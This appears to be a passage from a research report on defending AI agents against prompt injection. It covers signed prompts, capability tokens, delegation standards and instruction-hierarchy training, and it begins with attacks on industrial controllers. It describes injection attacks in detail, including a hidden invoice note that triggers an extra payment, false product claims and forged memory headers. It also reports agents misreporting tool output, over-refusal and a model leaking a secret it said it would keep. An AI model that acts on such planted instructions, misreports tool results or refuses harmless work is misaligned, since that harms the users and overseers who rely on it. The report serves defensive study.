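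### Why exposure to the internet mattered as much as the protocol

An attacker's command takes effect only if it reaches the controller and the controller accepts it. Both happened in the July attacks. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) explains that many of the affected controllers were connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. On a closed network, the same controllers would still have accepted the commands, but an attacker would have had to break into the network first.

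Exposure also weakens authentication where a plant has it. Anyone on the internet can guess passwords, look for a way around the check, or send malformed messages like those that broke nearly every DNP3 product in Crain and Sistrunk's tests. Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its products during the investigation with Unit 42, and blamed exposure and configuration. But when someone does find a flaw, controllers exposed to the internet will be attacked first. Exposed controllers may also be getting easier to find. In August 2026, US authorities warned that hackers were using AI to target exposed Siemens controllers in several industries.

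CISA and the FBI therefore tell utilities first to take their controllers off the public internet and to route any remote access through a gateway or similar device. Rockwell similarly said on 10 August, according to Cyware, that setting a password is not the primary mitigation. The FBI and EPA also recommend leaving the key switch in the "run" position. This would have blocked Triton, because a message over the network cannot turn a physical switch.

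Utilities may not know which controllers are exposed. CISA warned that operators, vendors or system integrators (the contractors who assemble control systems) may have installed modems that appear in no records and that routine scans miss. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, which could let an attacker use the same successful method against many customers. A contractor's standard installation can spread a weakness, as the copied OPC UA certificate did.

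Not every system can be disconnected, since an unstaffed pumping station needs some kind of remote link. Private links are harder to reach, but attackers have entered those too. Cyware cites a December 2025 attack on a Polish heat and power plant in which the intruders got from an internet-facing firewall into the distribution company's private mobile network. WITS PSA had considered insiders the only threat on such networks. In Lviv, the attackers were also inside the heating company's network before they sent any Modbus commands. A controller that cannot authenticate commands has little protection against intruders who have got that far.

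### Was missing authentication exploited in every major attack?

Sharif (2026), in *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems*, states that the absence of message-level authentication "has been exploited in every major ICS [industrial control system] attack". The paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. It proposes signing every command that AI agents send to industrial equipment. Its abstract is more cautious and refers only to "numerous" attacks.

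| Source of the commands | Incident | What followed | Effect of message authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A station with no right to send them | Maroochy, 2000 | Sewage spills | Prevented, if someone had changed the keys when Boden left |
| A station with no right to send them | FrostyGoop, 2024 | Two days without heating | Prevented, if the check also covered firmware |
| The owner's workstation or control software | Ukraine, 2015 | Blackout of up to six hours | No difference |
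| The owner's computers, running the attackers' program | Ukraine, 2016 | Blackout of about an hour | Harder |
| The owner's engineering workstation, running the attackers' program | Triton, 2017 | Plant shutdown | Harder |
| A stranger's computer, often reaching a controller with a default or missing password | US utilities, 2026 | Loss of control, low pressure, flooding | Prevented, if the owners had switched it on |

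The table supports a weaker claim than Sharif's. As far as public accounts show, none of these controllers required proof of who sent each command. But an attack exploits a missing check only if the check would have hindered it. Authentication would have hindered five of the six attacks, to very different degrees, but not the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Sharif lists that attack as an example and correctly describes its commands as unsigned, but signing them at the master would not have prevented the blackout.

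Triton, which is also on the list, supports the claim in part. The other four examples are weaker:

- **Stuxnet (2010)** reached the controllers of Iranian centrifuges through infected engineering computers, so it belongs with Triton in the table. Some of its components carried valid digital signatures, made with private keys stolen from two hardware companies.
- **Oldsmar (2021)** involved a dangerous chemical setting at a Florida water plant, which an operator quickly reversed. The change came through the plant's own control screen, whose commands would have had valid tags. A former city manager later said that an employee had probably made it by mistake.
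- **Colonial Pipeline (2021)** was a ransomware attack on a fuel company's business network. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, and there is no public evidence that the attackers sent commands to its controllers.
- **IOCONTROL**, which Sharif dates to 2025, is malware that runs on industrial and other connected devices. A tag on each command would not necessarily stop someone from installing software on a device with a weak password.

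Sharif leaves out Maroochy, FrostyGoop and the 2026 attacks on water systems, the three cases where authentication would have helped most. With those included, the word "numerous" in the abstract is reasonable.

The draft's list of threats also includes an AI agent that an attacker has subverted through prompt injection. Signing would not stop that agent's commands, just as it would not have stopped the commands from the Ukrainian workstations.

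## What does a signature on a prompt prove?

A signed prompt is an instruction that carries a cryptographic tag showing who issued it. The tag covers only that instruction. An agent also reads emails, web pages and files that the signer may never have seen, and these can change what the agent does. Researchers have proposed several ways to sign prompts since 2024, which differ in the strength of their cryptography and in how much they still rely on the model.

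### A secret word for "delete"

*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) describes an early version of prompt signing that uses no cryptography. An encoder rewrites the owner's request before the agent's model reads it, so that "delete this file" becomes "toeowx this file". Its prompt or extra training makes the model output a working delete command only for the secret word, and an error command for the ordinary word. A stranger's email never passes through the encoder, so a request there to delete everything should produce only the error.

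Suo built one version by prompting GPT-4 and another by training a smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither version produced the working command for any of the attackers' requests. The smaller model also rejected or mishandled some genuine requests, and got 87 percent of direct requests and 73 percent of multilingual ones right. The attackers used ordinary words for "delete", so the test does not show what would happen if an attacker tried to learn the secret word.

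The word works more like a password than a signature. A real authentication tag depends on the whole message, whereas "toeowx" is the same in every request, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it. It also doesn't protect the rest of the sentence, such as the name of the file to delete. The encoder is itself a language model, and it missed about 3 percent of requests that only hinted at deletion.

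### Signed labels on each part of the prompt

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real digital signatures. The application divides the prompt into segments, labels each one as trusted or untrusted and as instructions or content, and signs each segment together with its labels. An ordinary software gateway verifies every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. The model then receives the labelled text and is told to follow instructions only from trusted segments.

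Peh, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, tested this on restaurant reviews containing a planted instruction to give a perfect rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 260 of 300 planted instructions without the labels and none of 300 with them.

The signatures probably had little to do with that improvement. None of the 300 notes contained a forged label, so the labels and the added orders must have changed the models' behaviour, and Peh did not test the same labels without signatures. The signatures mattered only in one separate test, where a review contained a fake trusted segment and the gateway rejected it. The gateway can therefore guarantee that a label is genuine, but not that the model will follow it.

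### Authenticated prompts and authenticated context

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) moves more of the checking out of the model. Because a model may be misled, ordinary software checks each tool call before it runs. Mohan Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the design extends, and Vinay Rao works for ROOST.tools.

An agent usually breaks a request into smaller ones. Asked to analyse quarterly sales, it may generate a new prompt to search a particular report for revenue figures. In this design every prompt is a record

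*P* = (text, id, parent, policy, *σ*),

where *σ* is a signature over the other fields. Each new prompt also carries the text and signature of its parent, the prompt it came from, and of the root, the user's original request. Software can use these to check where a prompt came from. Because a prompt stores only its parent and the root, the record does not grow as the chain gets longer.

The policy lists what the agent may use (*A*), what it may not use (*D*) and further limits, such as read-only access. When the agent derives a new prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

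*A*(new) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(new) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

A derived prompt can have fewer permissions than its parent but never more, however the model words its requests. If the parent may read the sales and customer databases and the tool may read sales and payroll, the new prompt can read only sales. A ban on password files in the root prompt applies to every prompt derived from it.

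Authenticated context protects the agent's memory in a similar way. After each tool call the software computes

*H*(*n*+1) = SHA256(*H*(*n*), *σ*, *r*),

where *σ* is the signature on the call and *r* is the result. SHA256 is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. If an attacker later inserts a line into the history stating that the user is an administrator, the fingerprints no longer match. A sequence number stops replays, and the software can require proof that one step, such as removing customers' names, finished before another begins.

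The chain protects a tool's result only after it arrives. If the tool fetched a web page containing a hostile sentence, the chain preserves that sentence unchanged.

Even the root prompt carries the agent's signature, not the user's. The signature therefore shows that the agent's software recorded a request as Alice's, but not that Alice made it. DNP3 has the same gap because it doesn't identify the user behind the master. A companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), adds temporary keys tied to each user's login. The platform issues those keys, so anyone relying on them still has to trust the platform.

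### Six attack categories and 174 test cases

Rajagopalan and Rao report in *Protecting Context and Prompts* that they detected every attack in six categories, with no false alarms. The categories are injected instructions, disguised text, gradual rewording, false memories, chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and replays. They do not say how many cases they ran and left the details to appendices.

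In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao blocked all 174 test cases, again with no false alarms. The cases are 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks and settings, so the test set is much less varied than 174 separate attacks would be.

Cryptography alone stopped only one of the 11 patterns, an attack on session identifiers. Rajagopalan and Rao class the other ten, including prompt injection, as stopped by policy. In their reconstruction of an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser, hidden instructions in a document led the model to request a file of credentials. The request had a valid signature, but the software refused it because the policy banned file paths containing the word "credential".

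A perfect score thus shows that the policies covered the attacks in the test, but it is little evidence of protection against attacks that the policy's author did not foresee. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this, call policy writing their biggest limitation ("garbage in, garbage out"), and state that their method does not verify intent. For gradual rewording, they rely partly on an optional model that scores how far a request has drifted from the original. They describe this model as advisory, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of deterministic security across all six categories.

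| Proposal | Checked by ordinary software | Left to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Suo | Whether the output is the working command or the error | Encoding the request and recognising the secret word |
| Peh | The signature on each segment | Following instructions only from trusted segments |
| Rajagopalan and Rao | Signatures, history, sequence numbers and policy | Choosing each tool call, and the optional drift score |

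### The message and everything else

Let *m* be the owner's message, *σ* its signature and *d* everything else in the context. Verification establishes that

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*) = 1 ⇒ a holder of the private key matching *pk* issued *m*,

apart from a negligible chance of forgery. The agent, however, chooses its action *a* with probability *p*(*a* | *m*, *d*). The content *d* affects the action but plays no part in the verification.

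For the signature on *m* to settle what the agent does, *d* would have to make no difference:

*p*(*a* | *m*, *d*) = *p*(*a* | *m*, *d*′) for every *a*, *d* and *d*′.

An agent that satisfied this condition would write the same summary of every email. Any useful assistant violates it, so the signature cannot limit the influence of *d*.

Suppose an attacker can forge a signature with probability *ε*, and can write a document that causes a harmful action with probability *q*. An attacker who can try either will succeed with probability at least max(*ε*, *q*). Modern signatures make *ε* roughly 1 in 2¹²⁸. If *q* is 1 in 100, a stronger signature makes no practical difference.

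Software can still use a signed message to limit the possible actions. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) proves that, if the cryptography holds, an attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an action past its gate unless a signed template allows it. The gate guarantees that the action *a* belongs to *L*(*m*), the set of actions the templates allow. The unsigned text *d* can't authorise anything, but it may still influence which action the agent picks from that set. Limiting the set to one action removes this influence, but it also leaves the agent with nothing to decide.

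### Paying an invoice

Suppose Alice signs the message *m*, "Pay invoice 4417 from Northfield Supplies." The agent opens the invoice, *d*, which is for £2,400 and gives an account number. Its notes field also contains an instruction for whoever processes it to pay an overdue balance of £9,000 into a different account.

Alice's signature is valid. Her message contains neither the amount nor the account number, so the agent has to take both from the invoice. If the model treats the note as part of the job, it makes a second payment with Alice's authority, even though nobody has forged or altered anything she signed.

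Northfield could sign its invoices too. This would stop an outsider from changing the account number in transit. But a valid signature on *d* shows only that someone with Northfield's key issued the invoice, not that Alice owes £9,000. The signature would still be valid if Northfield were dishonest, if an intruder controlled its billing system, or if the system had copied a stranger's comment into the notes before signing.

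The agent learns only that Northfield said *d*, not that *d* is true or that Alice wants what *d* asks for. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested a similar case with agents that choose software packages. One package's description falsely stated that a competitor's development had been frozen. The false claim changed the agent's choice in all 72 test pairs without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one, so the signature gave almost no protection in this test. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Without signatures, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across eight model versions.

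Alice would do better to sign a narrower request, for one payment of at most £2,500 to the account she already has on file for Northfield. Ordinary software could then reject the £9,000 payment because it is too large, goes to a different account and is a second payment. A padded bill for £2,490 would still pass. To prevent that, Alice would have to read the invoice, which is the job she wanted to hand over, and enter the amount herself.

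### Signed purchases the user did not want

There is measured evidence of the same problem in online shopping. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the user signs an intent, the merchant signs a cart and the user's wallet signs a payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) pointed out that these signatures protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that led to it.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, put hostile text in product descriptions and tested AP2's sample agents. Planted instructions corrupted the cart in 56 percent of trials, for example by adding an item or changing a price, but the signatures remained valid. A false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, led the agent to recommend a more expensive one in 73 percent of trials. These rates are for Google's small Flash-Lite models and for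 wordings the researchers had refined against an undefended system. The false claims worked on a model from another company only 1.2 percent of the time.

The researchers' defence compares the signed cart with the listing the user saw. This catches altered carts without false alarms, because the items or prices no longer match. It can't catch the false claim, because the cart and the listing still match. In that case the software can only ask the user to confirm the more expensive choice, or enforce a budget the user has already set.

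AP2's designers describe preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" in their security document and rely on limits in the signed mandates to contain the damage. But Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for purchases a user confirms in person left those limits empty. A developer who starts from that sample gets the signatures without the limits that were supposed to make them useful against injection.

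### Hardy's compiler

The invoice agent has authority from Alice but follows instructions in someone else's text. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an older program with a similar fault. Around 1977, Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.

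One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the company. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for each write.

Signing the user's request would have changed nothing, since the request really came from a permitted user. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it.

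*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) applied a similar idea to agents that delete files. The software held a token, hidden from the model, that allowed deletion only in one folder. Validly signed records then carried hostile requests to the model, as if a legitimate program had collected and signed a stranger's text. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder, and the software blocked every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the models used links inside the folder that led out of it. A simpler check that looked only at the text of the file path would have allowed all 34.

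When the hostile request named a target inside the folder, the agent deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. The token limited the damage a stranger could cause, but the software could not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one a stranger had prompted.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security engineers may be wrong to compare the two attacks. Parameterised queries (also called prepared statements) stop SQL injection because a database handles commands and data by separate mechanisms, whereas a language model has no such division to enforce.

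He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have repaired its compiler by making it specify the right authority for each write, but a programmer can't rely on a model to keep its owner's wishes separate from a stranger's text.

David C therefore advises developers to restrict an agent's actions with ordinary software and to log failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries. An organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk may have to do the task without a language model. He also recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

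Applied strictly, this rule would stop the invoice agent from paying. After reading Northfield's invoice, the agent could do only what Northfield is allowed to do, and Northfield isn't allowed to draw on Alice's account. The agent could prepare the payment, but Alice or a separate program would have to release it. That extra step seems sensible for large payments but annoying for small ones.

The argument is persuasive for a model that reads instructions and data together, but it does not rule out designs that track data's influence from outside the model. Peh's result of no successful injections in 300 attempts does not refute the argument, because the attackers did not adapt to the defence.

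### What signatures still stop

Signatures are still useful. Leong planted a false record in an agent's memory, with a header marking it as high-authority and an order to delete files. Under a system prompt that did not forbid deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each obeyed in all 150 trials. Without the header, they obeyed in 0, 36 and 62 percent of trials, respectively.

In a later test, Leong had software check a MAC on every record before the model could read it. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Since such a check always gives the same answer to the same input, this result shows that the software worked as designed, but doesn't measure how well it would resist a determined attacker. The check also has to cover every route into the context. When it covered only memory records, a false instruction could still arrive as tool output.

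When prompts must be signed, a stranger cannot pose as the owner just by writing an official-looking header. The stranger would have to steal a key or plant text in something that a legitimate program will sign.

### Delegating authority to an agent

Signatures can also show which powers a person gave an agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. Its design uses three signed records, called tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set out what the agent may do, when its authority expires and how to revoke it.

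For the invoice, Alice would log in, register her agent and sign a delegation for payments to listed suppliers, up to £2,500 each, until Friday. The bank could check all three tokens before accepting a payment, to establish that it was dealing with an agent, whose agent it was, and what Alice had allowed.

South and colleagues think limits written in ordinary language are too unreliable to use alone, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They suggest that a model translate the user's wishes into precise rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. The software can ask for approval in unusual cases, though people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading them. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CIBA, an OpenID Foundation standard that lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one the agent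 uses. With CIBA, Alice could see the payee and amount on her phone before the money left her account.

Delegation gets harder when one agent passes work to another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that the receiving system verify every link in the delegation chain, and that no agent pass on more authority than it has. But *AI Identity* found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain.

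Signed delegations also help in a dispute. Because Alice signs with her own private key, the bank can show a third party what she authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes AP2's signed mandates and receipts as an evidence trail for each transaction. Alice could use such a trail to show that she had authorised only one payment to Northfield.

The trail may not show why the agent made the second payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent opened a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. To trace the £9,000 payment to the invoice's notes field, the software would have to record where the agent got the amount and account number for each payment.

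## How reliably do models follow an instruction hierarchy?

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instruction sources that developers train a model to follow when instructions conflict. It matters even when prompts are signed, because a signature only shows where text came from, and the model must still act on that information. The best models tested in 2026 follow the hierarchy in more than 97 percent of fixed tests. Some weaker models fail most tests in which the conflicting instruction comes from a tool, and attackers who can keep trying have also made strong models violate the hierarchy.

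### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI. They ranked the developer's system message above the user's message, and the user's message above anything a tool returns. They argued that models of the time often gave all three the same priority, like a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights.

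A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless, so the researchers created two kinds of training example. In the first, the instructions agree. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model learns to answer as if the lower one were not there. For web browsing, they trained another model to write misleading instructions into search results, and treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

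They used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to attack rose by up to 63 percent on the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack they had excluded from training. Simply describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well.

The trained model refused more requests in two sets of harmless requests that looked like attacks. Refusing harmless requests, called over-refusal, is the easiest way for a model to score well on security tests while becoming less useful. Wallace and colleagues also expected the model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

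### What the ranking leaves open

OpenAI later added a level for developers, between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule in terms of sets. Let *C*(*i*) be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the system, and let *B*(*i*) be the responses still allowed after that level. Then

*B*(*i*) = *B*(*i*−1) ∩ *C*(*i*), if at least one response is in both sets;

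*B*(*i*) = *B*(*i*−1), otherwise.

If the system message limits answers to "Yes" or "No" and the user asks for a poem, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the request for a poem.

The hierarchy rule settles conflicts, but a stranger's instruction may not conflict with anything. For example, if Alice signs a request to pay invoice 4417 and doesn't mention a second payment, the rule, read literally, would let a note in the invoice add one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) avoids this by treating any action that higher-ranked sources didn't authorise as a conflict.

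Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output, which is too strict for some jobs. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company's next model will be released. An agent asked to summarize new emails should only report the question, but an agent asked to reply to them should answer it, unless the system message forbids sharing project details. The email has the same role label in both cases, so the model has to use the rest of the context to decide whether to act on it.

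### How IH-Challenge generates and grades conflicts

Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, train models with reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (10 March 2026) describes three ways this training can go wrong. A model may fail because the task is hard, not because it misjudged which instruction ranks higher. A second model that judges the responses can make mistakes. A model can also earn high scores by refusing everything.

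The IH-Challenge tasks are therefore simple ones, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. Each has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty space for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the response against the higher-ranked instruction. The persuasiveness of the lower-ranked message does not affect this check.

During training, an attacker model fills the empty space with a message. It tests the message on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the response passed, and revises the message, up to a fixed number of tries. The attacks therefore get harder as the model improves.

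To limit over-refusal, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden. For example, the higher-ranked message might give a password and state that it is not confidential, and a model that refuses to reveal it fails. When Guo and colleagues removed this group, average resistance to attack rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent. However, the score on over-refusal tests worsened from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

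### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Its average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, though the gains were uneven.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted injections in OpenAI's fixed internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisted attacks in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
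| Followed the system over the user | 84% | 95% |
| Followed the system over the developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resisted human attackers who adapted | 64% | 88% |
| Handled harmless requests that looked forbidden (IH-Challenge) | 79% | 100% |
| Won chat comparisons with an older model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

In its announcement, OpenAI puts the last two rows under the heading "No capability regressions", although the chat score fell by five points. A separate user preference score fell from 46 to 40 percent. These drops are modest, but users would probably notice them.

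The test with human attackers is the most informative because they could change tactics. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people, gave each ten assignments and usually offered a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded in 36.2 percent of assignments against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. Their success rate fell to 7.1 percent when a second copy of the trained model checked its responses. All the assignments used task types from training, so the trained model might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

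Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the trained GPT-5-Mini, which they kept fixed. The attacker's success rate rose throughout its training, but a check on the responses slowed the rise.

### Twelve levels of authority

Role labels let a developer rank instructions at only a few levels. A coding agent may take instructions from a configuration file, a saved memory and another agent. A group chat may include both administrators and ordinary members under the single label "user". *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes training for five levels and reports that no published method had gone beyond three or four.

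Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, write a rank beside each instruction in the prompt. If a rank 4 instruction asks for tabs and a rank 2 instruction asks for four spaces, the model should use spaces, because rank 2 takes priority over rank 4. Their benchmark has 853 coding and instruction-following tasks with up to 12 ranks, and none of the instructions are disguised as attacks.

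Leading models of early 2026, such as GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, passed only about 40 percent of the tasks. A model passes a task only if it follows every instruction that should take priority, so the pass rate is lower than the rate at which models follow individual instructions. The coding tasks have an average of six style instructions that should take priority. If a model follows each one independently with probability *p*, it follows all six with probability *p*⁶. A 40 percent pass rate then implies *p* ≈ 0.86, or higher if some failures came from faulty code.

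Difficulty with the ranking still accounts for part of the failure. Accuracy fell as Zhang and colleagues added ranks, even when they kept the number of winning instructions the same. Changing only how the prompt displayed the ranks lowered accuracy by more than 8 percent for some leading models. Results also changed when the researchers used different numbers in the same order, which should not affect a model that is comparing ranks. Every conflict was within a single message, so the benchmark tests how well models use written ranks and provides little evidence about how they handle role labels.

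### Instructions from users and instructions from tools

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the security company HiddenLayer, tested role labels directly in *IH-Benchmark*. In 499 of their scenarios, a user asks for something that the system message forbids. In another 1,824, the user makes an ordinary request, and the conflicting instruction is in an email, web page or other tool result. Some of these scenarios use simulated coding, shopping and health-support agents, whose actions change what happens later in the test.

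Each of the 32 model configurations ran every scenario five times. Overall scores, which give the two kinds of conflict equal weight, ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent.

| Model | Kept to the system's rule against the user | Kept to the user's task against a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
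| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When instructions did not conflict, the models succeeded in more than 96 percent of cases on average, so most of these failures come from the conflict. Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on conflicts with users but very differently on conflicts with tool results. A company that tests an agent only on conflicts with users could therefore miss the agent's main weakness.

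The models protected data and actions more reliably than the content of their answers. When tool results were hostile, the models followed limits on disclosing information in 80.3 percent of tests, but followed requirements on the answer's language and format in only 49.8 percent. More seriously, when a tool result contained an instruction to misreport the tool's output, they resisted in only 45.4 percent of tests. An operator who relied on such an agent's summary of pump readings would have the same problem as one whose outstation sends unauthenticated reports.

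The models' average compliance rose from 63.4 percent with no warning about tool results to 76.2 percent with a detailed one. Grok 4.20's compliance rose from 31.0 to 88.9 percent, while Qwen 3 235B's stayed at about 5 percent. A developer can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

Kariyappa and Suh studied why reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, break the hierarchy. They looked for the first step that went wrong. The model may overlook a relevant instruction, misstate it, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but still give an answer that violates that ranking.

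They took existing tests with a known conflict and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user's. Failures generally became more common as the gap grew. On tests of answer format, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when there was no gap, but more often overlooked the system's instruction when the gap was long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tests mainly at the last step. In one safety test, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it in its answer.

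These diagnoses depend on the written reasoning, which may not match the computation that produced the answer. In another experiment that avoids this limitation, the system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7 percent after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. But when Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered correctly almost every time.

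This suggests using the model to check itself. One method looks for conflicts in the context while the model is drafting its answer, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. This increased the typical response time by 17 percent. The other method reviews the finished draft. It increased the typical response time by 48 percent and cut failures on the tests about form by 81 to 99 percent across three models.

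The gains were smaller against attacks that adapted to the model. For GPT-5.3, the best reduction was 45 percent, compared with 86 percent against fixed attacks. In many attacks that got past the first method, the check had detected the conflict but the model still complied.

### Prompt injection in system cards

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Unlike most benchmarks, these results often cover repeated attempts, which is closer to what a real attacker would do.

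The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent of the time. The actual figure is lower, so some targets probably resisted however often the attackers tried. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, from the same period, succeeded more often, at rates as high as 92 percent.

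Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attacks depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without extra safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The same model resisted every hostile tool result in the HiddenLayer benchmark, so a perfect score on fixed wording evidently doesn't mean that a model can withstand a persistent attacker.

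Later results are better, though not in every setting. VentureBeat reports that attackers who adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03 percent of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09 percent with safeguards. The attack methods probably differed from those used on Opus 4.6, so these figures can't be reliably compared with that model's perfect coding result. A Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts gives a clearer comparison, with attack success falling from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

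Browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true success rate is zero. If attacks worked in 2.3 percent of similar scenarios, a sample of 129 would still show no successes about 5 percent of the time, since 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05. A new kind of attack could also succeed where the tested ones failed. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces newer Anthropic models, so these figures don't describe the company's current best.

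TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, the same pattern as in the HiddenLayer benchmark. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model might break the hierarchy by following a tool's text even though it distinguishes that text from the user's, or because it processes the text as if the user had written it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) examines the internals of models for evidence of the second explanation.

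As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, *h*, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one property from that list. Ye and colleagues trained theirs to estimate

*P*(role | *h*),

where the role is system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning or the model's answer to the user.

In ordinary conversations, the label and the style of the text nearly always match. A probe trained on these conversations might learn to recognise questions, for example, and appear to detect the user label. To rule this out, Ye and colleagues took passages from web pages and put each one under all five labels. Because the wording was the same under every label, the probe could learn only from the label's effect on *h*.

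They then applied the probes to a real conversation with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning, and the user's text 3 percent. When they removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they put the entire conversation under the user label, the probe still classified the reasoning by its style rather than its label, giving it an 85 percent probability of being reasoning and only 2 percent of being user text.

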